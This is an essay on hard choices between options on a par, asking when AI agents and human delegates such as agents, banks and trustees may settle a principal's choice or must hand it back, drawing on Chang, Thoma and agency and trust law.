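Chang proposes in *Human in the Loop!* that machines should recognise hard choices and return them to people. She doesn't want to restrict machines to giving advice. Banking algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage, and she doubts that any government could stop machines from making choices for people. But in a hard choice, she writes in a passage quoted by Wang, "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". People already intervene at other points, such as to authorise or stop a weapon, but under her proposal the machine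 would stop whenever the options are on a par.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang with the roboticist Nick Hawes, to develop the idea in simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a choice between two differently qualified candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values mattered most, and its answer would affect the algorithm's later decisions. The team was also working on an app that would take users through the values at stake in a personal choice and suggest commitments that might settle it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help a person who is committing to an option, but denies that this help can make a choice rationally determinate if the options' values do not already do so.

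In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, a student journalist suggests that a system without parity would still do well in every easy case. Chang answers by comparing such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who always went along with them would become the person the parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive for a lifetime of large decisions, but much less so for a single hotel booking.

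Wang objects that people often cannot take a hard choice back from an AI system. A self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and returning each of them to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. Wang expects the same difficulty in automated trading, healthcare and war. People have also long relied on ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI should meet a higher standard. Wang suggests that part of the reason is that AI systems are often more general than older software and people supervise them less closely.

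Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons, and that no AI system responds to such reasons. But the reasons that matter here are the principal's, and a system could detect that her options are on a par without having any reasons itself.

The two positions are closer on timing than they first appear. Wang says that the failure to identify hard choices deserves most attention where systems choose neither very often nor very fast. An AI agent handling a job offer that expires at six has hours to reach the principal, while a car may have half a second. A driver can still decide before setting off how much comfort she would give up to arrive sooner. She would then choose the policy herself, though she would not make each choice under it.

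### Asking for information and asking for authority

A machine might also ask a person to choose because it is unsure what she wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn them by observing people's choices. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, calls this ingenious but argues that behaviour will not reveal the details of people's commitments, which come from their wills. Goodman adds that a person may not have a preference until she chooses. He cites psychological research in which people's apparent preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose between options or price them.

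If Chang and Goodman are right, uncertainty is an unreliable reason for a machine to ask. Suppose an AI agent aims only to satisfy its principal's existing preferences. By its estimate, she is equally likely to prefer Lisbon or Barcelona, and going to the wrong city would be as bad for her as losing 100 euros. Booking without asking then carries an expected loss of 50 euros. If answering a message takes attention she values at 5 euros, the agent should ask. Once it estimates a 98 percent chance that she prefers Barcelona, the expected loss from booking Barcelona is only 2 euros, and it should book without asking.

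Now suppose the agent learns that she has thought about both cities and has no preference. Neither booking can go against her preference, so the expected loss is zero. Asking would still take attention she values at 5 euros, so the agent should book either city without asking. The same reasoning applies to the job offer. The loss from a wrong answer might be far more than 100 euros, but the agent would multiply it by a probability of zero. If this agent could reliably identify hard choices, it would stop asking in the cases that Chang wants machines to hand back to people.

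The designers could tell the agent to count preferences the principal will form later. If the agent asks her to choose, she might come to prefer Barcelona, and the agent could then book it. But if the agent books Lisbon and describes it warmly, she might come to prefer Lisbon without being interrupted. The agent has no reason to favour asking unless a preference she forms by deciding for herself has some special standing. She may also have a general wish to be consulted. An agent that asked for this reason would be respecting her wish to decide, and would no longer be trying to find out which city she prefers.

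The remaining reason to ask her is that the choice is hers to make. If she answers "Barcelona", her answer makes Barcelona the city to book, whatever her old bookings suggest. With better evidence, the agent may not need to ask her for information, but even a perfect forecast of her answer would not give it her permission. She can give that permission in advance by telling the agent to choose, even though it learns nothing about her taste in cities from this.

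A formal example in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) shows how a machine could have a reason to give up a choice that doesn't depend on gaining information. A robot can perform task A, perform task B, or bind itself to perform whichever task a person selects by pressing one of two buttons. She can reach either outcome if the robot binds itself, but only the one it picked if it performs a task without binding itself. A robot that aims to increase what people can achieve therefore has a reason to offer her the buttons before it knows which task she wants. But having the power to choose is different from having the authority to choose, and this reasoning alone would give the robot just as much reason to offer the buttons to a passer-by.

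### One user or everyone

It is clear whose authority counts when an AI agent books a holiday for one person, but less clear when a designer or regulator controls how thousands of systems behave. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. A system might stand in for what she calls a low-level agent, such as its user or the kind of worker it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who can set policy for many systems at once.

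Thoma gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A system that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose the second accident, where that number is 1.5 rather than 1. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She thinks it would be hard to fault them at all if the chance of saving three were only 34 percent, although the expected number would still be higher at the second accident, at 1.02.

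A regulator who must set one rule for a hundred independent cases faces a different decision. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Insisting on the certain rescues seems unreasonably cautious here. If the system stands in for individual coordinators, its designers should therefore allow it to be cautious, perhaps through a setting that each rescue centre controls, but if it stands in for the regulator, it should maximise the expected number of lives saved.

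The strength of this argument depends on how many cases the rule covers. With the 34 percent chance, over a hundred cases, always choosing the second accident saves only 102 people on average and has about a 46 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. The rule would have to cover more than 30,000 cases to bring the chance of doing worse below 0.5 percent.

Thoma sees drawbacks to both approaches. Systems that respect individual caution will almost certainly save fewer people overall. Systems that follow the regulator's view impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ, and take control of decisions that individuals used to make. They may also leave users feeling responsible for choices they would never have made. Thoma doesn't think designers can avoid these problems by saying that a system represents everyone involved, because they must still frame the decision from one point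 of view.

Thoma's argument for the regulator's view doesn't apply to hard choices about holidays. Lives saved can be added up, and over many cases one rule will almost certainly save more. But if a million travellers each find Lisbon and Barcelona on a par, sending them all to one city doesn't increase the total of anything their choices depend on. A provider that gives beauty a weight of 0.6 will still send them all to Barcelona, because it scores 7.0 to Lisbon's 6.8. Each booking may be permissible, but the provider has settled a million hard choices the same way without asking anyone. Thoma notes that designers can respect reasonable disagreement by leaving such decisions to individuals, which the provider could do here by giving each user a setting.

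Some choices can't be set separately for each person. Goodman considers an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must treat men and women fairly. He cites a review that found more than twenty-one definitions of fairness in machine-learning research, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three plausible fairness conditions cannot in general all hold at once. Goodman regards some of the definitions as on a par and concludes that only people can commit to one. But the algorithm must apply the same definition to all applicants, so they cannot each choose their own. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that developers should give affected groups ways to dissent during design, training and deployment. An applicant could then help to choose the definition of fairness the algorithm uses, though others might still outvote her.

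## Agency law on silent, ambiguous and discretionary instructions

In agency law, an agent's power to act depends on the wishes of the principal, the person he acts for. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take a step if, when he takes it, he reasonably believes the principal wishes it, based on what she has communicated to him by words or conduct.

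### What an agent may reasonably believe

An agent can have actual authority even when he is wrong about what the principal wants. Suppose the principal writes a note telling her assistant to accept any job offer above a certain salary, but forgets to exclude jobs abroad as she intended. If the assistant has no way of knowing this, he has actual authority to accept a job in Oslo on her behalf.

English lawyers disagree about where authority comes from. In 1964, Lord Justice Diplock described actual authority as the product of a "consensual agreement" between principal and agent (quoted in Legal Guide's *Contracts & Obligations*). Reynolds and Tan (2018), in *Agency Reasoning*, say the principal confers it by a one-sided act, which would explain why she can withdraw it at any time, even in breach of contract. They mention a puzzle for students in which an agent acts while the document authorising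 him is lost in the post. Under section 2.01 he seems to lack actual authority, because his belief cannot rest on a document he never saw.

Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), explains how an agent should read instructions. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning governs, however unusual. Otherwise the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, considering the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty. The agent may then do what the principal specified or implied, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. For example, a driver sent across the country with a package may buy petrol at the principal's expense.

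An agent's incidental authority covers the means to an end the principal has chosen, and courts do not extend it to new ends. In an Open Casebook example, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, so Adam can sign a purchase contract. But the seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause sending any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. The example follows a 2018 decision in which a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning had signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

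The instruction to book a week in Lisbon or Barcelona is an easier case, because the principal named both cities and so designated either booking. Authority under section 2.01 depends on what she wishes her agent to do, and she can wish her agent to decide without preferring either city. The agent therefore has authority whether she is indifferent between the cities or finds them on a par, as long as she has handed over the choice. An instruction to deal with her letters, by contrast, does not hand over the choice of a job.

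Section 8.09 also requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 requires reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work, unless doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else. This duty is especially useful when the principal doesn't realise she has a choice to make.

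Reynolds and Tan describe two disputes over what estate agents must disclose. In *Kelly v Cooper*, an agent in Bermuda had just sold a house near her client's to the businessman Ross Perot. Perot wanted more property in the area and might have paid more for the client's house, but the agent did not mention him. The court excused her, partly because estate agents must be free to act for many clients at once. In *Premium Real Estate v Stevens*, New Zealand's Supreme Court held an agent liable for hiding that a prospective buyer renovated and resold houses. In both cases the seller's decision looked easy, and the missing fact might have made her reconsider.

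### Instructions to the buyer for a menagerie

DeMott works through a series of cases about an agent who buys animals for the owner of a menagerie, starting with an instruction that seems to leave nothing open.

An instruction can settle a choice on the day the principal gives it and leave a related choice open a month later. For example, the owner says "Buy no more horses", and then a horse dies. The agent may not replace it if "no more" means no further purchases, but may if it means no more horses than the menagerie already has. The owner had no reason to say which she meant, because both readings required the same conduct while all the horses were alive. The agent must now work out what she would want in the new circumstances. A replacement is consistent with the order if she gave it because the stables were full, but not if she gave it because she was short of money.

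Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority to take an action also ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to it. If the owner had told the agent to buy two more horses and the stables then burned down, her failure to cancel the instruction would not by itself authorize the agent to go ahead with the purchase.

In the next case, the owner gives the agent 100,000 dollars to spend "as you see fit". This is about as close as agency law comes to letting a delegate settle an open choice. The agent can buy zebras rather than llamas although the owner has never compared them, and she cannot disown the contract because she would have chosen llamas. DeMott explains elsewhere that a principal's general consent, given in advance, stays in the background while the agent negotiates. It binds her to the transactions it covers even if she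 would by then prefer not to be bound. (Some powers, such as making gifts, may still need an express grant.)

An agent with discretion must still use his best judgment for his employer's benefit, according to a headnote in Federal Cases, a collection of early American decisions. If the agent judges zebras and llamas equally good for the menagerie, the rule doesn't stop him from picking one. It contains nothing like Chang's objection to arbitrary choice between options on a par. But if he buys zebras because his daughter likes them, he hasn't used his judgment for the owner.

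Suppose the agent instead buys cobras, knowing that the owner can't stand them. The purchase is outside his authority, even though her instruction put no limit on which animals to buy, because he cannot reasonably believe that she wishes it. She had already made that choice, so "as you see fit" did not leave it to him, even if he is right that cobras would draw a crowd. The case would be harder if he had only heard a rumour that she disliked snakes. Sending her a short message before an expensive purchase would then be a sensible precaution.

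In the final case, the agent uses the money to buy an animal from himself. Section 8.03 forbids this even if he guesses the owner's taste perfectly, because an agent may not deal with the principal as the other party to a transaction within the agency. Under section 8.06 she can consent, but the agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly with her. Her consent must also concern a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course of the agency. General permission to spend as the agent sees fit does not meet these conditions.

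This strictness is valuable when options are on a par. If an equally good llama had been available for less, the owner could show that she lost money by buying the agent's. But if the agent's llama is on a par with someone else's zebra, she cannot show that the zebra was the better purchase. If she had to prove a loss, the agent could settle every such choice in his own favour. Under section 8.03, she only has to show that he sold her his own animal without her informed consent.

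The rule applies only to agents, and a business that makes a choice its customer left open is not always an agent. DeMott describes a service run by the travel company Priceline, whose customers bid for a hotel room by giving their dates, an area, a minimum star rating and a price, without knowing which hotel they would get. Priceline chose a hotel with a rate below the bid and kept the difference without telling them. Customers sued, arguing that Priceline was their agent and owed them loyalty. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because the customers had not shown that Priceline acted under their control.

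### Two buyers at the same price

In all four menagerie cases, the owner's wishes, or what the owner would agree to, limit what the agent can do. Another case raises the question of whether a very weak wish has the same effect. Two buyers offer an agent the same price. The agent knows the owner slightly prefers one, but sells to the other because that buyer gives to the poor.

The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who discusses agency in *Legal Interpretation* (2010), would allow the sale, but DeMott would not. Part of his reasoning appears in *From the Bottom Up* (1997), his earlier work on informal instructions, such as those employers give domestic staff. Greenawalt argues there that subordinates often have no responsibility to do what a superior wants until the superior tells them to do it, and that more than one act can faithfully carry out the same instruction. On this view, the agent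 did what the owner asked by selling at the best price, and the owner's slight preference between the buyers never became an order.

DeMott's answer fits the Restatement better. Section 2.01 refers to what the principal "wishes", with no exception for wishes that are weak or that she has not turned into orders. Since the price is the same, the agent knows which sale the owner would choose, but makes the other one for a reason of his own, in effect using her property to support a cause she did not choose.

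Greenawalt's position has some moral appeal, because the owner loses almost nothing and a good cause may benefit. It also leaves the agent some room to act as a decent person rather than just follow instructions. But the agent has to judge both how little the owner cares and how much the cause deserves, and someone who feels strongly about the poor may misjudge both. In most real sales, the agent can easily tell the owner about the buyer's charitable giving and let her decide whether it outweighs her preference.

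If the owner has no preference, DeMott's objection to the sale mostly no longer applies. The agent can reasonably believe that she wishes to sell at that price, and selling to either buyer would not go against her wishes. He has to break the tie, and choosing by a buyer's generosity seems at least as good as tossing a coin. But section 8.02 forbids him to take a material benefit from either buyer in connection with the sale.

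But the agent should be careful about what "no preference" means. An owner selling a used horsebox is probably indifferent to who buys it. An owner selling her childhood home may have no preference between two names on a list, but form one when she hears that the first buyer would demolish the house. She had no preference because she lacked a fact that the agent had, so his duty to pass on information requires him to tell her before he chooses. If she knows everything relevant and still finds the buyers on a par, he should ask whether she wants to choose or leave it to him.

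### Ambiguous orders

In the horse case, events exposed an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. In other cases, the principal's words have two meanings from the start. The classic authority on who bears that risk is the House of Lords' 1872 decision in *Ireland v Livingston*. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within his price limit and sent that. He refused it, and the parties disputed whether the order required a single cargo of roughly the full amount.

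The agents won. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent adopts one in good faith, the principal cannot reject the result on the ground that he meant the other, since his own unclear writing caused the trouble. In a 1955 banking case, Mr Justice Devlin added that the agent's reading need only be reasonable, even if the other turns out to have more support. American courts took the same approach. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a dispute over freight rates to Bombay and Calcutta, a New York court cited the English decision with approval.

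The rule sometimes protects an agent who has not followed the most probable meaning. Greenawalt imagines a housekeeper, Kent, whose employer has written that he should shop on Monday. She often confuses days of the week, and Kent thinks it 55 percent likely that she meant Tuesday. Greenawalt suggests that Kent might still do best to go on Monday, because stating the day correctly was her responsibility and she is more likely to forgive him for following her words than for wrongly correcting them. Kent should shop on Tuesday only if he is confident that she made a mistake. Greenawalt also considers treating the instruction as if it left the day to Kent, who could then go when the meat was fresher.

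When Livingston placed his order in the 1860s, communication with Mauritius was so slow that the agents could hardly have asked him about every doubtful phrase. The English courts were less forgiving by 1983, when Lord Justice Robert Goff held in *European Asian Bank v Punjab & Sind Bank* that the older rule applies only if the agent acted reasonably in relying on his own interpretation. If the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document, he said, it may well be right for the agent to seek clarification "if time permits", especially with modern communications. In a 2001 case, Mr Justice Toulson said that the agent must both interpret the instruction reasonably and behave reasonably in acting on that interpretation without asking.

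Seymour (2009), in *Cooper v National Westminster Bank Plc*, applied this approach to a bank that had noticed that a letter could be read two ways and chosen the reading that saved it money. David Cooper had paid £135,040, including a fee, for a banker's draft of 213,327 euros. The bank was supposed to post a replacement draft to him in Dublin but left it at the branch. In July 2003 his solicitors complained that more than 213,000 euros should have been in his account and asked the bank to confirm that the "full amount" was there, with interest, although the account was in sterling and paid no interest.

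The letter could have meant that the bank should convert the draft at the current exchange rate, which would have given Cooper £148,992, or that it should refund the original price with some interest. The bank cancelled the draft, refunded the £135,040, and added £2,000 as interest and £500 as a gesture of goodwill. That left it £11,452 better off than if Cooper had collected his draft. Its staff had recognised both the ambiguity and the potential profit, referred the matter up through several managers, and taken legal advice. The judge held that the obviously correct advice was to ask Cooper which he wanted.

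*Cooper* is an easy case, because the bank had plenty of time and a financial interest in not asking. An agent with nothing to gain may also have a duty to notice a likely mistake. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked him what he meant. The House of Lords found that the bank had not been careless on the facts, but did not question that it owed a duty of care.

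These cases concern principals who knew what they wanted but expressed it badly. Asking Livingston whether he would take a smaller cargo, or Cooper which sum he expected, would mostly have revealed what they already intended. The principal who asks for a week in Lisbon or Barcelona has left nothing to clarify, and an agent who asks which city she meant may be handing back the task she delegated. But if the cheaper booking turns out to be non-refundable, the agent has a reason to consult her, because she could not have considered that when she gave the instruction.

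A duty to seek clarification also does not give the agent a general power to question a clear decision. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to transfer £700,000 from her bank account to the United Arab Emirates. Her bank telephoned her before each payment, and she confirmed each one. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Leggatt (2023) held for the UK Supreme Court that the bank had no duty to hold back the payments on the ground that she might be the victim of fraud. A bank must carry out a customer's clear and authorised instruction promptly, even if it thinks the instruction unwise. Its duty of care matters where the instruction is unclear or the contract leaves the bank a choice, such as how to transfer the money.

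### When the principal cannot be reached

Lord Justice Goff's qualification "if time permits" leaves open what an agent may do when there is no time to ask the principal. Greenawalt discusses a story that the law professor William Eskridge adapted from a nineteenth-century book. Georgia, who is going away, tells her employee Kent to buy soupmeat every Monday from a particular shop. The shop burns down. Kent can't reach Georgia during his errand, so he buys the meat from another shop.

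Later Georgia writes that she is worried about the children's cholesterol and wants Kent to buy more fruit and bran. He learns that soupmeat is full of cholesterol and switches to chicken. Then the city introduces rationing, and he stops buying meat because it would use up too many coupons. Each step is a sensible response to something Georgia said or to a change she could not have foreseen, but her original instruction gives him less and less guidance. Nearly any employer would want Kent to use the second shop. Whether a family should give up meat to stretch its rations depends much more on what that family values, and by then Kent has had months to write to her.

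In another of Greenawalt's examples, a basketball coach whose team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left tells her players not to shoot. One player, Cheryl, then receives the ball, unguarded, under the basket. Like Kent, she must choose without waiting for an answer, and she has only a moment. The coach may have meant to forbid every shot, or to allow one this easy, or she may never have considered it. If Cheryl thinks the coach probably would want the shot but isn't sure, Greenawalt says she may still do better to follow the literal words, as Kent might with the shopping day.

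In English law, the doctrine of agency of necessity covers some emergencies in which a person acts without authority to protect another's property or interests. It applies only if the person could not get instructions in time, the action was reasonably necessary, and the person acted in good faith for the other's benefit. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), storms and then a strike delayed a cargo of tomatoes on its way from Jersey to London. The railway company sold the tomatoes locally because they were going bad. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because it could have contacted the owner before the sale.

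*Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924) shows that being unable to reach the principal is not enough to establish a defence of necessity. London fur dealers had bought furs for a merchant in Bucharest, but the First World War prevented them from sending the goods or getting instructions, and they sold the furs to others. The court rejected their defence because the furs would have kept in storage and the dealers had not acted in good faith.

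An emergency of this kind rarely involves a hard choice, because almost any owner of rotting tomatoes would rather get some money for them than nothing. The doctrine lets someone act without permission when there is little doubt about what the owner would say, so it does not generally let them settle questions on which people's values differ.

Accepting the job offer that expires at six is not necessary to save something the principal already has, and it would commit her to leaving her mother and friends. Her instruction to handle her correspondence gives the delegate no reasonable basis for believing she wants that. The delegate may ask the employer for more time, explain why she hasn't replied, and keep trying to reach her. If these efforts fail, the delegate should let the offer lapse, which the law does not treat as exceeding authority.

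### Adopting or being bound by an unauthorised choice

Suppose the delegate accepts the job anyway. If the principal is pleased when she comes home, she can ratify the acceptance. Reynolds and Tan describe ratification as conferring authority retrospectively. She can ratify by telling the employer that she agrees, or by conduct that shows it, such as turning up for work on the first day.

Ratification gives the principal an advantage, because she can see how things turned out before deciding whether to adopt her agent's act. The Restatement's chapter on ratification limits this advantage. She must ratify the whole transaction, so she cannot accept the salary and reject the move. She is not bound if she ratifies without knowing the material facts. She cannot ratify once the employer has withdrawn, or after a fixed time that determines whether the employer is liable. The six o'clock deadline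 might therefore defeat an approval given the next day, unless the employer is still willing to hire her. English law has been more generous to principals on withdrawal. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), the Court of Appeal held a man to an offer he had withdrawn before the company ratified its director's unauthorised acceptance.

Silence can amount to approval. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the agents' terms could be read as letting them make provisional contracts that would bind their principals unless the principals objected. The court held that a jury could infer assent if the principals then failed to object within a reasonable time. Cooper's bank argued similarly that it had credited his account, written to him and heard no complaint for eight months. The judge rejected the argument because the bank had presented Cooper with a decision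 it had already carried out. An agent who wants to treat silence as approval should therefore get the principal to agree to that first.

If the principal instead comes home and objects to an acceptance she did not authorise, she can usually disown it unless the delegate had apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, a delegate has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the delegate has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose the principal told the employer that her sister would settle everything about the offer, but privately told her sister not to accept. If her sister accepted anyway, the employer could hold the principal to the contract because, as DeMott notes, private limits on an agent's authority do not bind outsiders who are unaware of them. The sister would have broken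 her duty to stay within her actual authority and might owe the principal compensation.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the principal dismisses her agent without telling the people he deals with, section 3.11 lets them rely on his authority for as long as it is reasonable to believe he still has it. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) reports that the English Court of Appeal recently confirmed that a third party must make inquiries only if it has reason to believe the agent is acting without authority.

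A third party's protection therefore has no bearing on whether the agent was entitled to make the choice. The same email can breach the sister's duty to the principal and still be an acceptance the employer can rely on. Reynolds and Tan add that in English and Australasian law, apparent authority helps only the third party. If the principal later decides she wants the job, she cannot use her sister's apparent authority to hold the employer to the contract and must ratify the acceptance instead.

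## Powers that fiduciaries hold and choices the law reserves

An agent who is unsure what the principal wants can usually ask her, but a trustee may have nobody to ask. Suppose a father leaves 300,000 euros for his two daughters in a discretionary trust, which lets the trustee decide how much each receives and when. Ana needs all the money to open a restaurant and Beth needs all of it to train as an opera singer, so splitting it would help neither. The father is dead, each daughter wants the money for herself, and the trustee finds neither plan better. The father knowingly left choices like this to the trustee, and the law lets the trustee make them.

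The law reserves other choices for the person they concern. A delegate may make some of these only if the principal has expressly given him the power, and may never make others, whatever she has signed.

### How courts review a trustee's choice

If the trustee gives the money to Ana, Beth can go to court, but the judge won't simply choose again between the restaurant and the opera. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty’s Revenue and Customs* (2013), usually called *Pitt v Holt* after the appeal heard alongside it. Mark Futter and another trustee had paid out money from two family trusts on the advice of solicitors who overlooked a tax rule, and Futter was left with a large tax bill. The court refused to undo the payments because trustees who conscientiously follow advice that seems competent have not broken their duty.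 A judge also can't normally intervene just because the trustees' thinking fell short of the highest standards or because the judge would have decided differently.

The court mentioned one exception, an impasse between honest and reasonable trustees. Suppose the father had appointed two trustees who had to agree, but one favoured Ana and the other favoured Beth. Neither trustee would have done anything wrong, but the money would not reach either daughter without a judge's help.

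Otherwise Beth has to find a fault in what the trustee did. He may have exceeded his power, for example by paying a cousin who is not a beneficiary. He may have acted in bad faith, or had an unauthorised conflict of interest, such as a share in Ana's restaurant.

He may also have used his power for the wrong purpose. DQ's *Trustee Decision Making* (2023) describes *Grand View v Wong* (2022), in which a trustee with the power to add and exclude beneficiaries removed every member of a wealthy family from a trust and replaced them with a trust for charitable and other purposes. The wording of the power covered this, and the trustee believed that the family business's founders would have approved. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several small jurisdictions, still held the change void. The power existed to further the beneficiaries' interests, so the trustee could have used it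 to choose between family members but not to choose philanthropy over the family.

The remaining ground is inadequate deliberation, which means that the trustee failed to consider something relevant or considered something irrelevant. The Privy Council decided a case of this kind in *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (Burrows and Rose, 2025). In 2006 and 2009 a trustee company moved about 98 percent of a family trust, worth 402 million US dollars, into new trusts for one branch of the family. Ashley Dawson-Damer, a widow from the other branch, was a beneficiary of the old trust but not of the new ones. Nobody consulted her, and she learned of the transfers only in 2013. The company had relied on old information about her finances from advisers who disliked her and who had themselves relied partly on newspaper reports.

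The Privy Council held that the company had broken its duty by acting without up-to-date information about the widow's needs and wishes. But it let the transfers stand because she could not show that a properly informed trustee might have acted differently. The trust's creator had intended it mainly for the next generation, she was very wealthy, and the company had kept back 2 percent as a safety net for her. Both sides accepted that a trustee does not break its duty merely by failing to consult a beneficiary. A trustee must therefore know what a beneficiary wants but need not ask her, although asking is usually the easiest way to find out.

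Lawyers disagree about how much someone in the widow's position should have to prove. Some would set a decision aside only if a trustee who had deliberated properly *would* have decided differently, and others if he *might* have. In *Pitt v Holt*, Lord Walker left this to the judge's discretion in each case. The choice of test matters especially when the options are on a par. If the trustee never asked Beth about her plans, he might well have chosen her after hearing them, but she could hardly prove that he would have, because neither daughter's case is stronger. The "would" test therefore leaves her almost no remedy for careless treatment of a hard choice, while the "might" test nearly always gives her one. The widow failed both tests because the creator's wishes pointed clearly the other way.

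Some places let courts look more closely at what a trustee decided. Kingsley Napley's *absolute discretion the right to be unreasonable* reports that a court in Jersey has claimed the power to set aside a decision that no reasonable trustee would have made, and that California requires trustees to exercise their discretion reasonably. The law firm itself thinks current law requires a trustee's decision to be properly reasoned, but doesn't require a result that most people would find reasonable. None of these standards would help Beth much if the trustee had listened to both sisters, because a reasonable trustee could have chosen either.

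### Why judges defer

Critics complain that American judges describe fiduciary duties in exalted language and then rarely overturn a fiduciary's decision. Criddle, in *The Method In Fiduciary Law’s Mixed Messages*, defends this combination using republican political theory, on which people are unfree if someone else has arbitrary control over them. Strict duties deny fiduciaries that kind of control, but a judge who replaces a fiduciary's decision may exercise it instead. Criddle's two tests for deference ask whether anyone entrusted the fiduciary with discretion over the issue, and whether the fiduciary or the court is better placed to serve the principal's purposes and the beneficiary's best interests. Together they give these results:

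| | The fiduciary has discretion over the issue | The fiduciary has no discretion over it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary better placed | Overturn only arbitrary or capricious decisions | Consider the fiduciary's view respectfully |
| Court better placed | Overturn only arbitrary or capricious decisions | Decide afresh |

Once a fiduciary has discretion, it makes no difference who is better placed to decide. A court would therefore defer strongly to the trustee's choice between Ana and Beth. But if the father's deed allowed payments only for "education", a judge could decide afresh whether opening a restaurant counts. Deference is sensible for hard choices. If the father's purposes favour neither daughter, greater expertise would not help the trustee or the judge follow them more closely, so the trustee's claim to decide rests on the father having given him the power.

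Smith and Lee (2014), in *Fiduciary Discretion*, reach a similar conclusion by treating fiduciary law as the policing of boundaries. They start with everything a fiduciary could do, then remove what is forbidden by general law, then by the contract, and then by the duty of loyalty. Discretion is what remains, and they see it as part of what people bargain for when they appoint a fiduciary, so a judge who later sees a better option should leave the decision alone.

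Judges still have to decide where the boundary lies, and Smith and Lee argue that they often do so by looking at industry customs and social norms. When a Delaware court asks whether directors arranged a fair price for a company, for example, it accepts valuation methods generally used in finance and looks for a range of reasonable values rather than a single figure. Custom can help a judge decide whether a trustee should have read both sisters' business plans or charged a particular fee, but it offers little guidance on the value of a singing career compared with a restaurant. Judges sometimes require more than is customary. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known exception Smith and Lee cite, a board approved a merger much as other boards of the time would have, but Delaware's Supreme Court found that the directors had not properly informed themselves about the company's value.

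As Nolan (2009) points out in *Controlling Fiduciary Power*, the difficulty behind all these rules is to limit the harm a fiduciary can do without abolishing the discretion that makes the power useful. Judges can check a trustee's honesty, information and conflicts of interest without making the choice for him. They can't check whether he ranked two options correctly if the options are on a par, because there is no correct ranking.

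### Adopting someone's ends and deliberating loyally

A trustee who knows that no judge will correct him must still decide what loyalty requires. Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, argues that every fiduciary's core duty is to adopt the principal's goals as his own and promote them. Laby disagrees with lawyers and economists who regard fiduciary duties as the terms people would have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing. Laby thinks their view implies that people could bargain all these duties away, but even a trust deed that is very generous to the trustee cannot permit him to act in bad faith.

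Laby takes from Kant the idea of adopting ends. Kant distinguished perfect duties, which mostly prohibit particular kinds of conduct, from imperfect duties, which require people to pursue an end but let them choose how. The distinction explains why a lawyer can lose a case and still have done the job properly, whereas a roofer who leaves the roof leaking has not. Judges ask whether a fiduciary's conduct fell within a range of reasonableness.

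On Laby's view, the trustee seems free to choose either daughter. Their father wanted them to flourish, and either payment would promote that end. Laby's account is less clear about the daughters' own ends, because the trustee cannot fully promote both. American trust law requires him to be impartial between beneficiaries with conflicting interests, but that duty doesn't settle whether he should pay for the restaurant or the opera.

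Adopting the principal's ends also doesn't give a delegate a new end that could break a tie between them. If the delegate handling the expiring job offer adopts both the principal's interest in her work and her love for her mother, he faces the same hard choice she would have faced. Laby expects a fiduciary to be sensitive to facts that bear on the principal's ends, so the delegate should at least notice that her ends leave the matter open. But noticing this doesn't authorise him to decide which end should shape her life.

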